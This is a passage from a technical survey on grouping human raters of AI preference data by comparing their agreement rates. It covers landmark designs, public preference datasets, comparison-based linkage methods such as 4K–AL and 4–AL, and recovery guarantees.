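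k₂ can compare responses. Two responses are alike under k₂ if the same raters prefer both of them, or neither, to some third response. That requires at least three responses to a prompt, and it would sort the responses into groups rather than the people. To use k₂ on raters, the analyst first needs triplets made up entirely of raters, which agreement rates can supply.

### Ranking agreement rates

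The agreement rate of two raters is the share of their overlap on which they made the same choice. Comparing the rates of two pairs of raters gives a quadruplet comparison, which shows which pair is more similar. In the example, A and B agree on 16 of 20 response pairs and C and F on 15, so A and B are more similar to each other than C and F are. Six raters form 15 pairs of raters, and hence 105 comparisons between pairs. Fifteen of these are ties, which leaves 90 quadruplets. In 50 of them, one rater belongs to both pairs, so the comparison is also a triplet, such as "C is more similar to F than to A."

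Because a computer produces these comparisons, getting another one takes almost no effort. Although the labels are fixed, an algorithm designed for active comparisons can look up any quadruplet for which the rates exist. Repeating a comparison does not reduce the noise, because the result comes from the same labels each time.

Turning agreement rates into comparisons discards information that ordinary clustering methods could use directly. In the example, 16 agreements against 15 and 9 against 5 both become "more similar", although the first difference could easily be due to chance. With 20 shared pairs, the difference between two rates near 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and 16 against 15 is a difference of five points. Ranking also leaves out how much data each rate is based on, so two raters who agreed on three pairs out of three rank above two who agreed on 45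 out of 50.

The number of comparisons can also be misleading, because they contain no information beyond the agreement rates. Five hundred raters yield 124,750 agreement rates and about 7.8 billion comparisons between them. If chance has made one rate too high, many comparisons that involve it will be wrong together, so a guarantee that assumes independent errors may not hold. Errors in human answers to separate similarity questions aren't usually linked like this.

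Ranking the similarities removes the need to choose a scale for them. When everyone has labelled the same pairs, agreement rates, k₁ scores and log-odds of agreement all put the raters in the same order, so a method that uses only the order gives the same result for all three, while one that averages similarities can give different results for rates and log-odds. Ranking also avoids relying on a fixed threshold. Suppose the six raters label another 80 pairs and are unanimous on every one. Agreement between A and B is now 96%, and agreement between A and D rises from 25% to 85%. A rule that grouped raters above 70% agreement would have separated A from D before but would now merge everyone, even though the order hasn't changed. This second benefit is modest, however. The new pairs compress all the rates in the same way, so an averaging method would also keep the same groups.

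The more practical advantage is that the analyst can leave comparisons out. Many ordinary clustering methods need a similarity for every two raters, even two who labelled only one pair in common. A comparison-based method can work from an incomplete set, so the analyst can keep only the comparisons that the data support, for example those where the agreement rates differ by more than chance would explain. The analyst can also compare Ana's agreement with Ben and with Carla only on pairs that all three labelled, since ranking doesn't correct for differences in difficulty, but this requires still more overlap between raters.

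### How little raters usually overlap

A developer who wants to train a reward model has good reason to spread labels thinly, since every new response pair teaches the model something about new text. This makes overlap scarce. Suppose that each of M response pairs goes to c raters, chosen at random from a pool of n. For one response pair, the chance that two particular raters are both among the c is c(c − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Over the whole dataset, two raters therefore share on average

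M · c(c − 1) / (n(n − 1))

response pairs. With 10,000 pairs, three labels each and 500 raters, the average overlap is 0.24. Each rater has labelled about 60 pairs, which sounds like plenty, but about 79% of all pairs of raters have nothing in common and their agreement rate is undefined. Most of the others share a single response pair, so their rate is either 0% or 100%. Three raters have a common response pair even more rarely, about 0.0005 on average, and no response pair has four labels. Fair triplets would be extremely rare in such a dataset, and fair quadruplets over four different raters could not exist.

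How much overlap is enough depends on how many of the shared pairs are contested. If raters follow their group's preference 80% of the time, two raters from the same group agree on a contested pair with probability 0.68 (both follow the preference or both depart from it), and two from opposite groups agree with probability 0.32. If we compare the agreement of two same-group raters with that of two other raters from opposite groups, breaking ties with a coin flip, the same-group couple comes out as more similar 68% of the time when each couple shares one contested pair, 87% with five, and about 99% with 20.

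If only one in five shared pairs is contested, an overlap of 20 pairs gives the right answer about 69% of the time, hardly better than a single contested pair would. The uncontested pairs add noise to both agreement rates and contain no information about the groups. Getting back to 99% would take an overlap of about 500 pairs.

### A common set of landmark pairs

The simplest remedy is to have all raters label some of the same pairs. The 500 raters in the example gave 60 labels each, or 30,000 in all. If they had all labelled the same 60 pairs, every two raters would have shared 60 pairs instead of 0.24, but the reward model would have had only 60 pairs to learn from. A mixture is more sensible. If 20 pairs are common to everyone, they take 10,000 of the labels, and each rater can still label 40 others.

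Kleindessner and von Luxburg call the general idea a landmark design. Their kernels gain information only when two objects have answers to matching questions, so a single triplet is useless on its own. They therefore pick a small set of landmark objects and compare every object with those landmarks only. For raters, the landmarks are responses, and the questions are the pairs formed from responses to the same prompt. Ten prompts with four responses each give 60 pairs, and a rater who ranks the four responses to a prompt labels six pairs at once.

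In their experiments, the way they chose triplets made a large difference. When they chose them at random, the kernels needed more triplets than embeddings did on most datasets. With landmarks, the kernels were competitive. One test clustered up to 10,000 images of handwritten digits using 30 landmarks and 150 triplets per image, with 15% of the triplets wrong. Each image had about a third of its 435 possible comparisons with the landmarks, so two images still shared around 50. On the largest set, k₁ approached the accuracy of the best embedding and took 100 seconds to compute, while the fastest embedding took 2,000. In another test, one embedding algorithm did no better than random guessing when given only landmark triplets. The errors in these tests were independent of one another, which makes them easier to handle than the habitual errors of real raters.

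Kleindessner and von Luxburg chose landmarks at random, or suggest using what the analyst already knows. For raters, a random set wastes effort on pairs that nearly all raters label the same way. In the six-rater example, using only the 11 contested pairs removes the misleading result, since C agrees with A on seven of them and with F on six. The analyst could have found those pairs from the totals, because each has at least two raters on each side, while the other nine pairs split 6–0 or 5–1.

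A pilot round could identify candidates in the same way. Repeated labels or an option to abstain could help exclude pairs on which raters split evenly because they had no preference. The choice of landmarks also affects which groups the analyst can find. Landmarks about political questions may separate the left from the right but miss a division between raters who prefer short answers and those who prefer long ones. Choosing landmarks because raters disagree on them also makes a population look more divided than it is across all prompts.

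### What public datasets allow

Most public preference datasets were built for other purposes, and few record everything needed to cluster raters. The table covers some of the main ones. A dash marks a figure that depends on how the work was divided among raters.

| Dataset | What it records about raters | Labels per rater | Raters on the same item | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Labels not separated by rater | Unknown | 1 per prompt | None |
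| PRISM | Pseudonymous identifier | Median 19 | 1 per prompt | None by design |
| Community Alignment | Identifier | Median 67 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Opening turns, mostly within a language |
| MultiPref | Individual labels | – | 4 per response pair | Depends on size of pool |
| HelpSteer2 | Individual scores | – | 3 to 5 per response pair | Depends on size of pool |
| DICES | Individual safety ratings | – | Several per conversation | Yes, but on ratings of safety |
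| PLURAL | Survey respondent behind each label | About 250, synthetic | 1 per prompt | None by design |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, attached a pseudonymous identifier to every rating and collected a detailed profile of each person. But participants wrote their own prompts, so no two of them judged the same responses. An analyst could create some overlap by comparing participants' preferences for models instead of responses. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and participants scored each answer from 1 to 100, which gives a ranking of those models. If the models appeared equally often and all four always answered, a participant with five or six conversations would have made about 32 comparisons among the 210 possible pairs of models, and two participants would share about five pairs. These would be poor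 substitutes for shared response pairs, because one person may have preferred a model for its answer about abortion and another person may have preferred it for its answer about a recipe.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap for a different reason. Language models wrote its roughly 500,000 preference examples from 2,000 people's answers to an international survey of values, with new prompts and responses for each person. Because the respondents all answered a common questionnaire, an analyst could still group them by using the survey questions as landmarks.

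MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several raters on every response pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual labels for both. Earlier versions gave only combined labels, and HelpSteer2's also left out examples with high disagreement, which are the most likely to separate groups. Comparing raters also requires rater identifiers and enough overlap between raters, which depends on the size of the pool. With four raters on each of 10,000 pairs, two raters share at least 20 pairs on average only if the pool has at most 77 people. Both datasets also allow ties, either as an explicit answer or as two equal scores, so an analyst has to decide whether two people who both saw a tie have agreed. In k₁ the natural choice is to enter a tie as zero, which ignores the pair.

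The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), comes closest to a landmark design. Its 3,603 raters in five countries chose the best of four responses at each turn, and 62,295 of the 90,256 conversations opened with a prompt from a prepared list. The conversations share only about 26,000 distinct sets of opening responses, so many raters judged identical text. After the opening turn, raters wrote their own prompts, so their comparisons no longer overlapped.

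Two raters who choose at random among the same four responses will agree 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two responses. Language also limits comparison, because the prepared list had 1,146 prompts in English that were translated into the other languages, so a rater in Brazil and a rater in France read different texts even when the prompt was the same. Within one language, a rater had about 17 prepared prompts on average. If the organisers assigned them evenly and at random, two raters would share only about 0.25 prompts on average. Having ten or more raters on a prompt helps in studying how opinions on it vary, but it doesn't ensure that any two raters can be compared.

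## Linkage clustering from comparisons alone

If enough raters overlap, an analyst can rank pairs of raters from most to least alike. Ghoshdastidar and colleagues worked out how linkage can turn such a ranking into a tree of clusters. Linkage repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. When each cluster has only one member, the ranking is enough to identify the most similar pair. Once a cluster has several members, linkage also needs a rule for measuring how similar two clusters are, and some rules need more information than the ranking provides.

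### Single and complete linkage

Single linkage measures the similarity of two clusters by their most similar pair of members, one from each cluster. Complete linkage uses the least similar pair, and average linkage uses the mean similarity over all such pairs.

Single and complete linkage need only the order of the similarities, not their values. For any two clusters, comparisons can find the most similar pair of items (for single linkage) or the least similar pair (for complete linkage) by elimination. Comparing these pairs across clusters then shows which clusters to merge.

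In the six-rater example, A and B agreed on 16 of the 20 response pairs, as did D and E, D and F, and E and F. These are the highest counts, so both methods begin by forming {A, B} and {D, E, F}. That leaves C, who agreed with A and B on 14 pairs each, with D and E on 11 each, and with F on 15.

Single linkage uses C's highest agreement count with each cluster, which is 14 for {A, B} and 15 for {D, E, F}. It puts C in the wrong group, with D, E and F, because of one misleading count. Complete linkage uses the lowest counts, 14 and 11, and correctly puts C with A and B. But it also relies on a single count. If C and B had agreed on only 10 pairs, complete linkage would also have put C with D, E and F.

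Psychologists have known about this property since the 1960s. According to the Psychometric Society's commentary on his 1967 paper on hierarchical clustering, Stephen Johnson emphasised these two methods and wanted results that depended only on rank order. He also found the compact clusters of complete linkage more useful than the long chains that single linkage tends to produce. C's link to D and E through F is a short chain of this kind.

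Both methods need at least order N² active comparisons for N objects, because finding the highest similarity means checking every similarity. Sorting all the similarities is always enough and takes order N² ln N comparisons. For 500 raters, sorting takes about two million of the 7.8 billion possible comparisons. With a passive set, the comparison that would settle a merge may be missing. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (Addanki, Galhotra and Saha, 2021) later adapted both methods to comparisons that can be wrong when two distances are close, but its algorithm also chooses which comparisons to make.

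### Why average linkage does not fit

Averaging the counts would make C's placement depend less on any one of them. C's mean count is 14 with A and B and 12.3 with D, E and F, so average linkage correctly groups C with A and B. But the order of the counts does not determine these means. Suppose the count for C and F were 30 instead of 15, and the counts of 16 were all 31. Every comparison would have the same result, but C's mean with D, E and F would rise to 17.3 and C would join the wrong group. An algorithm that uses only comparisons cannot distinguish these two cases.

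Johnson's colleague J. D. Carroll suggested using medians, which do depend only on order. C's median count is 14 with {A, B} and 11 with {D, E, F}, so this also works in the example. But finding medians requires sorting the similarities, which an analyst can't do if many comparisons are missing. Ghoshdastidar and colleagues designed two substitutes for average linkage that can use an incomplete set of comparisons.

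### 4K–AL: estimating similarities first

Quadruplets kernel average linkage, or 4K–AL, builds a proxy for the similarity between each pair of objects, then applies ordinary average linkage to these proxies. It assumes that two similar objects should relate to any third object in much the same way. The kernel k₁ applied the same idea to choices between responses.

The active version works as follows:

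1. Pick two objects at random and use their similarity as a reference.
2. Pick a random set of landmark objects.
3. For each object i and landmark k, ask whether i and k are more similar than the reference pair. Record +1 for yes and −1 for no.
4. For objects i and j, multiply their answers for each landmark and add up the products. The total, K(i, j), is the stand-in for their similarity.

The passive version can't choose a reference, so it uses every pair of objects as one and every object as a landmark:

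K(i, j) = Σ c(ir, kl) · c(jr, kl)

The sum runs over all third objects r and all reference pairs k, l. The term c(ir, kl) is +1 if the dataset records i and r as more similar than k and l, −1 if it records the reverse, and 0 if it records neither. A product is therefore nonzero only if the dataset contains both comparisons. If the dataset contains 1% of all comparisons, about one product in 10,000 is nonzero.

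With all 90 quadruplets from the six raters, C's stand-in similarity is 21 with both A and B. It is 15 with each of D and E and 20 with F, an average of 16.7 for the three. 4K–AL therefore correctly groups C with A and B. C agreed with F more often than with A, but C's pattern of agreement with the other raters is slightly closer to A's than to F's.

### 4–AL: comparing whole clusters

Quadruplets-based average linkage, or 4–AL, skips the stand-ins and compares one pair of clusters with another. It computes a balance:

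balance(G₁, G₂ ‖ G₃, G₄) = (for − against) / (|G₁| |G₂| |G₃| |G₄|)

Here "for" is the number of recorded comparisons in which a member of G₁ and a member of G₂ are more similar than a member of G₃ and a member of G₄, and "against" is the number with the opposite result. The product of the cluster sizes is the number of possible comparisons of this kind. The score of two clusters is their average balance against all pairs of clusters, and the two clusters with the highest score merge.

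When only C is left to place, six comparisons compare C's agreement with A or B to its agreement with D, E or F. C agreed more often with each of A and B than with D or E, but less often than with F. Four of the six comparisons therefore favour {A, B}, and the balance is (4 − 2)/6, or one third. Averaging the balances over all pairs of clusters, with zero for a pair against itself, gives a score of 4/9 for C with {A, B} and 2/9 for C with {D, E, F}, so 4–AL puts C with A and B. C's agreement with F decided its placement under single linkage, but here it affects only two of the six comparisons.

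This protection is weak at the start. When every cluster is a single object and no comparisons are missing, the pair at the top of the ranking gets the highest score, as in single linkage. If C and F had agreed on 17 response pairs, 4–AL would have merged them first, and linkage never undoes a merge.

### The planted hierarchy

To find out when each method succeeds, Ghoshdastidar and colleagues used a planted hierarchy, a random model with groups inside groups. They split N objects in half, split each half again, and so on for L rounds. This gives 2^L equal-sized clusters at the bottom, which they call pure clusters.

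Two objects in the same pure cluster have the highest average similarity. The average falls by a fixed step for each level one has to climb to find a cluster containing both. With three rounds of splitting, a top average of 0.8 and a step of 0.1, the average is 0.8 within a pure cluster, then 0.7, 0.6 and finally 0.5 for objects that the first split separated. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is then added to each pair's similarity. The difficulty depends mainly on the ratio of the step to σ.

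The model adds noise to the similarities, and each comparison is then correct for the noisy values. This suits agreement rates better than a model that flips each comparison separately, because an error in one agreement rate affects many comparisons. But the model also assumes that the noise in A and B's similarity is unrelated to the noise in A and C's. A careless rater, like C in the example, breaks this assumption by lowering their agreement with everyone in their group.

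Suppose there are two groups of raters, and each rater follows their group's preference 80% of the time. If every two raters share five contested response pairs, the step is about 1.7 times the noise. With 20 contested pairs, it is about 3.5 times the noise. If they share 20 response pairs but only one in five is contested, the step is about 0.7 times the noise.

### What the theorems require

For single and complete linkage, the sufficient condition is

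step/σ ≥ 4 √ln(N/η)

where η is the allowed chance of failure. At this ratio, it is very likely that no similarity strays from its average by as much as half a step. Similarities from different levels then never overlap, so both methods merge everything in the right order. For 200 raters and a 5% chance of failure, the ratio must be at least 11.5. Under the assumptions above, every two raters would have to share about 220 contested response pairs.

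Single linkage can't do much better as the number of objects grows. Ghoshdastidar and colleagues proved that, for large clusters, it fails at least half the time if the ratio is below a quarter of √ln(N₀), where N₀ is the size of a pure cluster. Single linkage needs a strong link to every member of a group to assemble it before joining it to another. One unusually high similarity between two groups is enough to join them too early, and this is more likely when the groups are larger. The proof doesn't cover complete linkage.

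4K–AL can succeed at a ratio that stays constant as N grows, because its stand-ins sum evidence from many third objects, which partly cancels the noise. The number of levels must also stay fixed, and the pure clusters must be large compared with √N. Under these conditions, order N ln N active comparisons are enough. The passive version needs order N^3.5 ln N of the order N⁴ possible comparisons.

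4–AL also tolerates a constant ratio, but its theorem assumes that the algorithm starts from small clusters that are already pure. If each contains between m and 2m objects, on the order of (N⁴ ln N)/m passive comparisons suffice. When two clusters merge, the new balance is a weighted average of the old ones, so errors don't grow as the algorithm builds the tree.

Ghoshdastidar and colleagues summarise the requirements for a fixed number of levels roughly as follows.

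| Method | Comparisons | Order of number needed | Ratio of step to noise | Starting clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | Active | At least N² | Must grow as √ln N | None |
| Complete linkage | Active | At least N² | Growth as √ln N is enough | None |
| 4K–AL | Active | N ln N | Can stay constant | None |
| 4K–AL | Passive | N^3.5 ln N | Can stay constant | None |
| 4–AL | Passive | N³ ln N | Can stay constant | Pure, and a fixed share of the true cluster size |

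These results show how the requirements grow, but they are a poor guide to the numbers needed in practice. The passive theorem for 4K–AL has a condition on cluster size that two groups can meet only with at least about 1,400 objects. With eight pure clusters, the minimum is about 200,000. The active theorem's constants are so loose that it applies only above a trillion objects for two groups and a 5% chance of failure.

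Pure starting clusters are harder to obtain for raters than for many other objects. An analyst could start by grouping raters by country or profession, but that assumes the raters in each group share preferences, which is part of what the clustering should test. Ghoshdastidar and colleagues suggest using passive 4K–AL to find the starting clusters. These clusters may not have to be perfectly pure. *When does bottom-up beat top-down in hierarchical community detection?* (Dreveton, Kuroda and colleagues, 2023) proves that average linkage can recover a planted tree in network data even if the starting clusters misplace a small share of the members. The method uses links between members instead of comparisons, so the result does not transfer directly.

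Some of the gap between active and passive comparisons is unavoidable. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Clustering Using Ordinal Queries*, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017) studied questions that ask which two of three objects are closest. If all the answers are correct, an algorithm that chooses its questions as it goes can recover the whole tree with at most N log₂ N questions, or about 1,500 for 200 objects. An algorithm that must fix its questions in advance needs on the order of N³ in the worst case, because the lowest groupings in the tree can be recovered only by asking about the right three objects. Analysts who want a few groups of raters seldom need that level of detail, and Perrot and colleagues obtained better guarantees for flat groups.

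### Tests on planted and real data

Ghoshdastidar and colleagues first generated planted data with eight pure clusters of 30 objects. They kept σ at 0.1 and varied the step from 0.02 to 0.2, so the ratio of the step to σ ran from 0.2 to 2. They gave the passive methods between 1% and 10% of the comparisons, or all of them. For 240 objects, 1% is about four million comparisons. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two clusterings match, averaged over the levels of the tree and over ten repetitions.

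Single linkage barely recovered the hierarchy even at the largest steps. Complete linkage did better, which suggests that its theorem is too pessimistic. Both 4K–AL and 4–AL recovered the tree exactly at lower ratios, and using fewer comparisons made little difference. 4–AL outperformed passive 4K–AL even without starting clusters. It did best when it started from clusters of five taken from the true groups, but an analyst would not have these in practice.

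The second experiment used three standard datasets:

- Zoo has 100 animals, each described by 16 features.
- Glass has 214 glass samples with nine features each.
- 20news is a collection of news articles, from which they sampled 200.

They computed similarities from the features, revealed between 1% and 10% of the comparisons, and ran 4K–AL and 4–AL. For the baselines, they embedded the data with t-STE or FORTE, then ran average linkage on the coordinates.

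These datasets have no known true tree, so they scored each tree with Dasgupta's cost. For each pair of objects, this multiplies their similarity by the size of the smallest cluster containing both, then sums over all pairs. A low cost means similar objects merge early. 4K–AL and 4–AL did at least as well as the embeddings. The embeddings were also sensitive to the number of dimensions. On Zoo, for example, t-STE got worse as the number of dimensions increased.

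The experiment favoured the new methods by giving them more comparisons. Each method received the same proportion of its own type of comparison, but the embeddings used triplets, and there are far fewer possible triplets than quadruplets. On Zoo, 1% of the triplets is about 4,900 comparisons, while 1% of the quadruplets is about 122,000. The results therefore don't show which approach does better with an equal number of comparisons.

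They also built trees of 60 cars from people's judgments of which of three cars was the most central. They had no true tree or underlying similarities to score these trees against, so they could only display them. An analyst with only comparisons between raters would have the same problem.

### Choosing between trees

*A Revenue Function for Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering* offers a score that needs only the comparisons. For a tree H, let H(i, j) be the number of objects in the smallest cluster that contains both i and j. A recorded comparison that i and j are more similar than k and l adds

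H(k, l) − H(i, j)

to the tree's revenue. The contribution is positive if the more similar pair meets in a smaller cluster, and a higher total is better.

One comparison among the six raters is that C is more like A than like D. In the correct tree, C first joins A in a cluster of three and D only in the full set of six, so this comparison adds 3 to the tree's score. In the single-linkage tree, C first joins D in a cluster of four and A only in the full set, so the comparison subtracts 2. Over all 90 comparisons, the correct tree scores 172 and the single-linkage tree 162, so an analyst who did not know the true groups could have picked the correct tree by its higher score.

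The revenue also leads to a simple clustering method. Each pair of objects gains one point for every comparison in which it is the more similar pair and loses one for every comparison in which it is the less similar pair. Perrot and colleagues had proposed these scores for finding flat groups. Maximising the revenue is equivalent to minimising Dasgupta's cost with these scores as the similarities, so the 2022 paper applies average linkage to them, in a method called AddS4-AL for quadruplets and AddS3-AL for triplets. AddS4-AL always makes the same first merge as 4–AL without starting clusters, and in the six-rater example it also puts C with A and B.

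To check whether revenue is a useful guide, the researchers returned to the planted hierarchy with eight clusters of 30. The method with the highest revenue was generally also closest to the true tree. This test also gave every method the same number of triplets. The table shows the average adjusted Rand index when the step was 1.5 times the noise.

| Triplets | AddS3-AL | Embedding (t-STE) | Triplet kernel |
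|---|---|---|---|
| 921,600 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 230,400 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 57,600 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 7,200 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.01 |

AddS3-AL did better than the embedding only with large numbers of triplets. At 57,600 triplets, almost 1% of all those possible, the embedding was still far ahead. An embedding assumes that a few coordinates explain all the comparisons, and this assumption seems to make up for missing data even though the planted similarities did not come from points in space.

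On eight other datasets, including people's judgments of food, cars and magazine covers, AddS3-AL usually achieved higher revenue than the embedding. But this measure favours AddS3-AL, which is designed to maximise revenue. AddS4-AL and 4K–AL performed similarly on several datasets, but AddS4-AL did clearly better on the cars.

The paper also proved that order N² log N passive triplets are enough to find a tree whose revenue is close to the maximum, if the triplets come from a single true tree. This is fewer than exact recovery requires, because mistakes at the bottom of the tree change the revenue very little. However, the stated constants apply only above about 400,000 objects, and finding the best tree may require an exhaustive search. Maximising the number of triplets a tree satisfies is no easier. *Triplet Reconstruction and all other Phylogenetic CSPs are Approximation Resistant* (2022)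 shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy meaningfully more triplets than a random tree.

Revenue can rank trees built from the same comparisons, but a positive revenue is not evidence of groups. AddS3-AL and AddS4-AL always produce a tree with a revenue of at least zero, even if the comparisons are pure noise. An analyst could get a more useful benchmark by repeatedly shuffling the labels on each response pair among the raters who gave them and rebuilding the tree each time. If the real tree's revenue is no higher than that of the shuffled trees, the labels are weak evidence for the groups.

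### Which methods suit preference labels

An algorithm can't choose which preference labels are collected, but it can look up any comparison for which the agreement rates exist. The choice of method therefore depends mainly on how complete the table of agreement rates is.

If all raters have labelled a common set of landmark pairs, the table is complete and every method can run. Single linkage is best avoided because of its theorem and its poor results on planted data. Complete linkage is simple, but one bad agreement rate can still distort its tree. 4-AL and AddS4-AL use more of the evidence, and the analyst can compare their trees by revenue. The analyst could also run ordinary average linkage, so working from comparisons alone is useful mainly if they distrust the scale of the agreement rates.

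With a complete table, the analyst can also use newer algorithms that choose their comparisons. Theorists were still concentrating on this active case in 2025 and 2026. *Learning-Augmented Hierarchical Clustering* (2025) assumes an algorithm that can request triplets, and Raychaudhury, Esmailpour and colleagues (2026), in *Metric k-clustering using only Weak Comparison Oracles*, assume one that can request quadruplets. Some clustering methods represent each of k groups by one central object and try to keep the total distance from objects to their centres low. Raychaudhury and colleagues proved that, with comparisons alone, no algorithm can guarantee a reasonable total unless it uses at least 2k − 1 centres.

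If many agreement rates are missing, 4–AL and AddS4-AL are the more natural choices. Passive 4K–AL can also run, but it can't use comparisons that lack a matching one. *Source code for cblearn.cluster._comparison_hc* (Conzelmann, Künstle and Perrot, 2022) provides an open-source version of 4–AL that accepts triplets. The user has to choose the number of groups, and according to the documentation, other methods may be better at finding flat groups. Triplets have an advantage for raters because, in a comparison of C's agreement with A and with F, C's general carelessness affects both rates and is less likely to reverse their order.

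The guarantees for passive data do not fully fit preference labels, because they assume that each comparison is missing independently and with the same probability. In a preference dataset, if two raters labelled no items in common, every comparison that involves their agreement rate is missing. If two teams labelled different batches, 4–AL could find groups within each team but would have no comparisons for matching those groups across teams.

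The data can also be poor even when many comparisons are available. In the earlier example of 500 raters who seldom overlap, about 4% of all quadruplets are available, more than the 1% that was often enough in the planted tests. But most of the agreement rates being compared come from a single response pair, so many of the comparisons are ties and the rest are very noisy.

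## Guarantees for recovering planted groups from few comparisons

The linkage theorems apply only when groups are very distinct or comparisons are very plentiful. Recovering a flat set of groups, without a tree, requires much less. Two papers prove guarantees for flat groups. Perrot and colleagues plant the groups in the similarities between objects, so their data are comparisons of similarity. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) plants them in people's preferences, so its data are preference labels. An analyst looking for groups of raters has preference labels, but a method that works from comparisons alone needs the guarantee for similarities.

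### Two sources of error

In the planted partition of Perrot and colleagues, where every two objects have a hidden similarity, two numbers determine how informative a comparison is.

The separation, δ, describes the similarities themselves. A within-group similarity exceeds a between-group one with probability (1 + δ)/2. If δ is 1, this always happens, and as δ approaches 0, the groups become indistinguishable. In the food data, a dessert may taste more like a main dish than like another dessert, so even a correct answer can rank a between-group pair as more similar.

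A recorded comparison is correct with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε is the crowd-noise parameter. People make no mistakes when ε = 1 and are almost guessing when ε is near 0.

If a comparison sets a within-group pair against a between-group pair, the answer favours the within-group pair with probability

(1 + εδ)/2

With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.75, the within-group pair is truly more similar 75% of the time and people answer correctly 87.5% of the time, so they choose the within-group pair about 69% of the time. Comparing two within-group pairs, or two between-group pairs, gives no information about the groups.

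### Adding up wins and losses

From the comparisons, Perrot and colleagues compute the win-minus-loss scores that AddS3-AL and AddS4-AL later used. Let c(ij, kl) be +1 if the data record i and j as more similar than k and l, −1 if they record the reverse, and 0 if they record neither. The score for quadruplets, AddS-4, is

AddS-4(i, j) = Σ c(ij, kl)

where the sum runs over all other pairs k, l. The score for triplets, AddS-3, counts only comparisons that have i or j as the anchor:

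AddS-3(i, j) = Σ [c(ij, ir) + c(ji, jr)]

where the sum runs over all third objects r.

Unlike the earlier kernels, these scores don't need matching comparisons, and we can update them as each comparison arrives. The table shows both scores for the six raters, using all the comparisons that their agreement counts allow.

| Pair of raters | Response pairs agreed on | AddS-4 | AddS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
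| A and B | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| D and E, D and F, E and F | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| C and F | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| C and A, C and B | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| C and D, C and E | 11 | −1 | −3 |
| A and F, B and F | 9 | −5 | −3 |
| A or B with D or E | 5 | −11 | −6 |

C still scores higher with F than with A. But C's average AddS-4 score is 3 with A and B and only 1.3 with D, E and F. The AddS-3 averages are further apart, at 3 and −0.7, because C's carelessness affects triplets less.

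Both scores are relative. Every comparison adds one point to one pair and subtracts one from another, so the scores over all pairs sum to zero, as *A Revenue Function for Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering* notes for AddS-3. Some pairs will have positive scores even in a population without groups.

Under the planted model, the expected AddS-4 score is higher within groups than between them by pεδ · n(n − 1)/2, where n is the number of objects and p is the share of comparisons in the data. The gap shrinks in proportion to both kinds of noise and reaches zero only if one of them removes all the information.

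### The semidefinite program

The next step is to turn the scores into groups. A partition of n objects can be written as an n × n matrix X. If i and j share a group of size c, the entry X(i, j) is 1/c, and otherwise it is 0. Perrot and colleagues look for the matrix that maximises

trace(SX) − λ · trace(X)

where S is the matrix of scores. The first term adds up the scores within each group and divides by the size of the group, so it rewards groups whose members score highly with one another. The trace of X, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the number of groups. The tuning parameter λ is therefore a price per group, and a higher price gives fewer groups.

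For the six raters and AddS-4, the correct partition has a first term of 33.3. Putting C with D, E and F gives 29.5, and putting all six in one group gives 0. Of the 203 ways to partition six raters, the correct one is best for any λ between 0 and 33.3.

Nobody could check every partition of 200 raters. The method therefore allows X to be any matrix that meets three conditions:

- No entry is negative (X ≥ 0).
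- Every row sums to 1 (X**1** = **1**).
- X has no negative eigenvalues (X ⪰ 0).

Every partition meets these conditions, but so do many matrices that blur the boundaries between groups. Optimising over all of these matrices is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. The best solution might be one of the blurred matrices, so the researchers had to prove that in favourable cases it is exactly the true partition.

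### A guarantee for any similarity matrix

Their proof rests on a proposition that involves no comparisons and no randomness. Suppose that some ideal matrix S̃ has a block structure, meaning that the similarity of two objects depends only on which groups they belong to. The proposition describes how far the real matrix S can depart from S̃ before the program stops returning the true groups. It uses three quantities:

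- Δ₁ is the gap between groups. For any two groups, take the average of their internal similarities and subtract the similarity between them. Δ₁ is the smallest such difference.
- Δ₂ is the largest error in any object's average similarity to any group.
- ‖S − S̃‖₂, the spectral norm, is the size of the strongest overall pattern in the errors.

If the smallest group has n_min members, the true partition is the unique best solution for every λ that satisfies

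‖S − S̃‖₂ < λ < n_min · min(Δ₁/2, Δ₁ − 6Δ₂)

Δ₁ can be positive even when members of one group are more similar to outsiders than to one another. Suppose one group has an internal similarity of 0.9, a second has 0.5, and the similarity between them is 0.6. The internal similarities average 0.7, so Δ₁ is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the proposition can still apply.

Because S can be any similarity matrix, an analyst could use the agreement rates directly. For 200 raters in two equal groups who all label the same contested pairs and follow their group's preference 80% of the time, satisfying the condition with 95% probability would take roughly 270 pairs. One rater's slips affect that rater's agreement with the whole group, so averaging over the group doesn't remove the error, and Δ₂ is larger than it would be if the errors in the agreement rates were independent. With independent errors, about 12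 pairs would be enough, compared with about 220 for complete linkage.

That figure is probably much too pessimistic, since 25 labels each would usually be enough for an analyst who already knew what the groups preferred. The factor of six in front of Δ₂ comes from adding up worst cases in the proof. Still, the figure shows how much a guarantee can depend on independent errors.

### How many comparisons are enough

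For the planted model, Perrot and colleagues then proved that AddS-3 and AddS-4 satisfy the proposition with probability at least 1 − 1/n under two conditions. With k groups of equal size, the number of passive comparisons must exceed a constant times

k² n (ln n)² / (ε²δ²)

and the smallest group must be larger than a constant times

√(n ln n) / δ

The same formulas hold for triplets and quadruplets. Doubling the number of groups, halving the separation, or halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons required.

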